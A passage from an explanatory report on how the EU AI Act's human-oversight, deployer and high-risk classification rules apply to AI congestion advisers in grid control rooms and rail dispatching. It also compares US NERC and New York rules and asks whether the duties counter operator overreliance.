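Under the Act, the provider of an AI system develops it and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses it at work. A grid company that buys an assistant is a deployer. A company that builds its own and puts it into service, as TenneT did with GridOptions, would be both provider and deployer.

Article 14 concerns design. The provider of a high-risk system has to build it so that the people overseeing it can:

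- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state

The degree of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German association for electrical engineering, adds that providers must build in limits the system cannot override. The system should also guide people on when and how to intervene. An AI that runs part of a grid would therefore need something like the early alarms in RTE's competition.

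The guide sums up the second duty as "prevention of automation bias", but the Act only requires that people be able to remain aware of it. A warning in the manual and an hour of training might be enough to make people aware of the bias. A provider would have to run an experiment to show that a design prevents it.

The duty to provide a stop function is easy to meet for a tool that only lists plans, because the operator can close the window. It is much harder to meet for software that operates switches, because power keeps flowing through whatever configuration the software leaves when it stops. The provider therefore has to work out in advance which configurations are safe to stop in.

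Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The deployer must also suspend the system if a serious risk appears, so operators need to be able to manage without it at short notice. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A grid company that forgets to enter a maintenance outage could therefore share the blame for the resulting bad plan.

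Neither article requires two-way communication. Article 14 protects an operator's power to reject a switching plan because a crew is in the substation, but the Act doesn't require the assistant to use that reason to search for another plan. The closest provision is the part of Article 15 on systems that keep learning in use. Providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as when operators favour the first plan on a list and the assistant learns to keep it first. The rule addresses this risk from feedback but doesn't require anyone to give operators a way to provide feedback.

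### Application dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including electricity supply |
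| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products covered by the laws in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The delay occurred partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

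A high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. GridOptions would therefore probably be exempt at first even if it counted as high-risk, though a state-owned grid company would have to check whether it is a public authority.

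It is unclear under the amendment whether retraining an assistant on operators' choices counts as a significant change of design. Adding a function that lets operators edit a plan and request a new search seems more likely to count. The exemption could therefore give companies a reason to leave an old one-way tool unchanged, even when the newer version would give operators more control.

The AI literacy duty already applies, including to tools that aren't high-risk. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The July amendment softened this to taking measures that support its development, and states that companies need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

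### Is a congestion adviser high-risk?

Annex III lists AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of electricity. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A fire alarm in a data centre is a typical example. The recital explains that the failure of such components may endanger people's lives and health on a large scale.

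McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, sets out three conditions that must all hold:

1. The provider intends the system to be a safety component.
2. The system's use concerns the management and operation of the electricity supply.
3. The company using it is a "critical entity", which a national government has designated under a separate EU law.

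A congestion adviser clearly meets the second condition. Large transmission system operators are likely to meet the third, but a company doesn't have to tell its suppliers whether it has been designated. It can instead require compliance in the purchase contract.

That leaves the first condition, which a system meets under the amended Act if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act excludes systems used solely for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience, where these are unrelated to safety, unless their failure would create such a danger.

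The case against high-risk status rests mainly on draft examples from the European Commission. Its page *Critical Infrastructure* excludes from that status a system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads in time. The Commission reasons that the warning is one safeguard among several and only adds to the operator's options, and that a false warning does not cause an outage. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, although it accepts that poor forecasts can affect grid stability.

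But the same page includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution and grid stability. A few lines later, it excludes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. These examples are hard to reconcile, because when a system supports a decision, a person normally checks its results.

The reasoning about false warnings also doesn't apply to advice. In the earlier example, a false warning would only have wasted the operator's time, but an assistant that recommended disconnecting one of the three parallel lines would have helped to overload the other two. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) supports this objection in its guidance on products, which gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently.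 The software's purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

For a company that is a critical entity, a reasonable reading of the drafts would be:

| Assistant | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of a forecast overload, alongside other safeguards | Probably not | Very close to the excluded outage warning |
| Lists switching plans for tomorrow to save redispatch costs | Probably not | Its purpose is cost, and people have time to simulate each plan |
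| Recommends switching minutes after a line has failed | Unclear | It supports a decision on grid stability, with little time to check |
| Switches by itself to prevent overloads | Probably yes | It protects equipment directly, and a failure could cut off supply |

Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, notes that under the draft guidelines a system can be high-risk even with human involvement, because its classification depends on its intended purpose. The provider states that purpose in its manuals and sales material. Software advertised as "prevents blackouts" is therefore more likely to be high-risk than identical software advertised as "cuts redispatch costs". The test for dangerous failures limits how far a supplier can avoid high-risk status through careful wording.

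A provider can sometimes exempt a listed system whose task is minor, such as converting files or preparing material for a later assessment. A congestion adviser is unlikely to qualify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that produces a specific recommendation plays a decisive part in the decision, so its task is not merely preparatory. Scoring or ranking input data doesn't count as a narrow procedural task either, so software that ranks alarms would probably not qualify. The provider of an agentic system also can't claim the exemption by dividing the system into small parts. An adviser that is a safety component will almost certainly be high-risk.

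The exemption also does not cover a listed system that profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work. This could affect an assistant that builds a personal model of each operator's stress or reliability. Annex III separately lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. A company's module for measuring its operators could therefore be high-risk even if its switching adviser is not.

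All of this could change. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft guidelines also predate the amended definition. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* reports that the final guidelines are expected at the end of 2026 and that many researchers and companies already consider the definition too narrow.

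The classification doesn't determine who pays if bad advice causes damage, because the Act contains no liability rules. The EU also withdrew a proposed AI liability directive. Its revised product liability law covers software, but the Florence School of Regulation points out that a claim for damage to the grid itself would depend on national law.

### Rail dispatching under product law

Annex III of the EU AI Act includes road traffic but not railways. Railway AI can only be high-risk through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, including the directive on rail interoperability. To qualify, the AI system must be a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require an independent body to assess that product.

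An AI system inside an interlocking would probably count as a safety component, but a tool that advises on the order of trains probably would not. Deutsche Bahn's ADA-PMB, for example, aims to reduce delay, and the interlocking still checks every route. The European Commission's draft on products states that inconvenience and minor loss of service don't count as endangering people. It also states that building an AI system into a regulated product doesn't by itself give it a safety function, so ADA-PMB's planned integration into the main control system should not change its classification.

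Wrong advice could still contribute to an accident when signals fail and staff rely on spoken permission, or when a list of track closures is out of date. The draft requires more than a theoretical possibility, so the provider would have to examine how often the tool is used in those conditions and what else would stop the train.

The Commission's road-traffic examples include a tool that translates between a control centre and drivers, because misunderstandings can be dangerous. If the same reasoning applied to railways, software that translates a dispatcher's phone call could be more safety-critical than software that sets the order of trains.

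Even a high-risk rail system would not come directly under Articles 14 and 26. The rail directive is in Section B of Annex I, and for products in that section only these parts of the Act apply directly:

- Article 6(1), on classification
- Article 60a, on testing in real conditions
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and contain the final provisions

Future rail rules are supposed to incorporate requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. Those articles cover human oversight by design, but the duty to assign competent people is in Article 26, so for rail it would have to come from rail safety law. The Act sets no deadline for the new rail rules.

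Read literally, these rules oddly apply the AI literacy duty to a dispatching adviser that is not high-risk but exempt a high-risk signalling system, because Article 4 isn't among the parts that apply to Section B. Air traffic control is in a similar position to rail, since the EU's aviation safety law is also in Section B.

Article 60a may be the most useful part for research projects. It lets national governments allow trials of high-risk rail AI in real conditions if they first adopt a framework for such trials and notify the Commission.

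### The oversight standards in preparation

The EU AI Act states duties in general terms and leaves the engineering detail to standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply. By October 2026, European Parliament Research had counted one such standard for the Act, on quality management. The standard on human oversight was still a draft.

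That draft is prEN 18229-3. Human oversight now has its own part in the series, whereas VDE's guide from February 2026 still placed it in Part 1 with logging and transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, lists 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry in Germany. According to the scope in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is more useful to a grid company that builds its own assistant than to one that buys an assistant.

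ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification from 2024, concerns the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how people observe a system's state, how control passes between person and machine, and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer. An operator faces these problems when taking over a grid from an AI that is about to fail.

The other, ISO/IEC 42105, is a draft that extends TS 8200. According to ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), it offers all types of organisations guidance on human control and monitoring throughout a system's life. National standards bodies began a 12-week vote on it in November 2025. Because it contains guidance instead of requirements, a company could follow only part of it without breaking any rule.

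None of the three published scopes mentions feedback from the operator to the AI. They describe a person who watches a system, controls it and takes over. The final texts could still cover feedback, since an operator who fixes one substation and requests a new search is exercising control in a broad sense. But none of the scopes includes a standard meaning for feedback such as "rejected because a crew is on site".

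### CEN workshop agreements and the safety exclusion

A full European standard often takes too long for research projects. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, offers a quicker alternative called a workshop agreement, which the interested parties write and approve among themselves. The crisis-management agreements on sensor data and incident reports are workshop agreements.

Under CEN's rules, the proposer first consults any committee that already works on the subject, which takes 30 days. If the committee objects, CEN's technical board decides whether the workshop may start. CEN then announces the first meeting at least 30 days ahead, and anyone can comment on the plan. A wider consultation on the draft is optional. AI4REALNET ends in March 2027, so it would have to begin almost at once to finish an agreement by then.

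A CEN workshop agreement is valid for three years, and CEN considers withdrawing it after six. The two agreements from 2023 are due for review in 2026. Standards bodies can turn a workshop agreement into a full standard at any time, but until then, following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

The rules also state that "a Workshop cannot deal with safety aspects", which seriously limits what one can do for control rooms. A workshop could probably agree on how a message records the forecast time, the list of options and the operator's reply, but it could not set the minimum warning an AI must give before it hands over control, or decide which switching steps need an operator's approval.

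Many useful rules fall between these two groups. For example, the format of the instruction to leave substation North alone until 18:00 is a matter of data exchange, but the rule that software must obey it protects the crew. A workshop could sensibly define the fields and their meanings, while each company's safety rules specify what software must do with them. A standards committee could later add common safety requirements. Suppliers should not present the workshop agreement as evidence that their assistant is safe, because the workshop was not allowed to consider that question.

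### NERC and New York

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 for control rooms. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, but none seems to deal specifically with AI advice in real-time operations. Its standards apply regardless of what software a company uses. For example, they require certified operators in real-time positions, and they require transmission operators to assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes.

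This approach avoids the argument over which tools are high-risk. An operator who follows a bad recommendation is in the same position as one who misreads a chart, and the company still has to keep the grid within its limits. But it puts the whole burden on the grid company, because these standards don't require a supplier to disclose when its assistant tends to be wrong or to design a screen that helps operators notice its errors.

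Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of all their AI uses within 60 days. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The commission's stated concerns include hallucinations, opaque systems, cyberattacks and software that fails outside familiar conditions.

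The order covers any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a day-ahead congestion adviser belongs in the inventory even though it would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk class. An inventory doesn't require anyone to improve a tool, but it would show regulators where operators depend on one. The order may not reach the state's high-voltage network, because it is addressed to utilities and the network is run by the New York Independent System Operator, a separate organisation under federal supervision.

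### Do the duties address the causes of overreliance?

Article 14 singles out automation bias in systems that give information or recommendations. But the Commission's draft examples exclude several tools from the electricity category, partly because they only inform an operator. If the final guidelines keep this approach, the duty to counter overreliance will often not apply to the tools most likely to cause it.

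Where the duties do apply, the power to override is the clearest of them but probably the least effective against overreliance, because people have to notice an error before they can override it. In the earlier set of 100 decisions, the operator was free to reject all nine wrong recommendations but still followed six. A stop button also depends on someone noticing the error, and neither helps when the assistant fails to show a problem.

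The duty to explain the system's limits could be more useful, depending on how providers meet it. The assistant in that example was right in 91 percent of cases, but wrong in seven of the ten unusual ones. An operator who reads only the 91 percent figure has little reason to be careful in a storm. Providers should therefore report accuracy separately for the conditions in which errors do the most harm.

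The evidence for awareness and training is mixed, as the flight-simulator and physician studies showed. Article 26 requires competent staff, but it doesn't require regular practice without the tool or set a minimum time for checking advice. A dispatcher may have the required training and authority and still be unable to oversee the tool if its advice expires within minutes.

Article 14 can also be read more generously, since it requires oversight to be effective, and VDE's guide treats oversight as a risk control that the provider must verify. An authority could reasonably conclude that a list of functions is not enough and ask for a test in which operators receive some wrong plans. To show with 95 percent confidence that operators follow fewer than one in ten wrong plans, they would have to catch all 29 wrong plans in a test of 29, by the formula used earlier for testing a retrained assistant.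 With eight operators, each would receive about four wrong plans, mixed with enough good ones to keep the error rate realistic. At an error rate of 9 percent, each operator would need to work through about 40 cases, which would take roughly two days in a simulator at 20 minutes a case.
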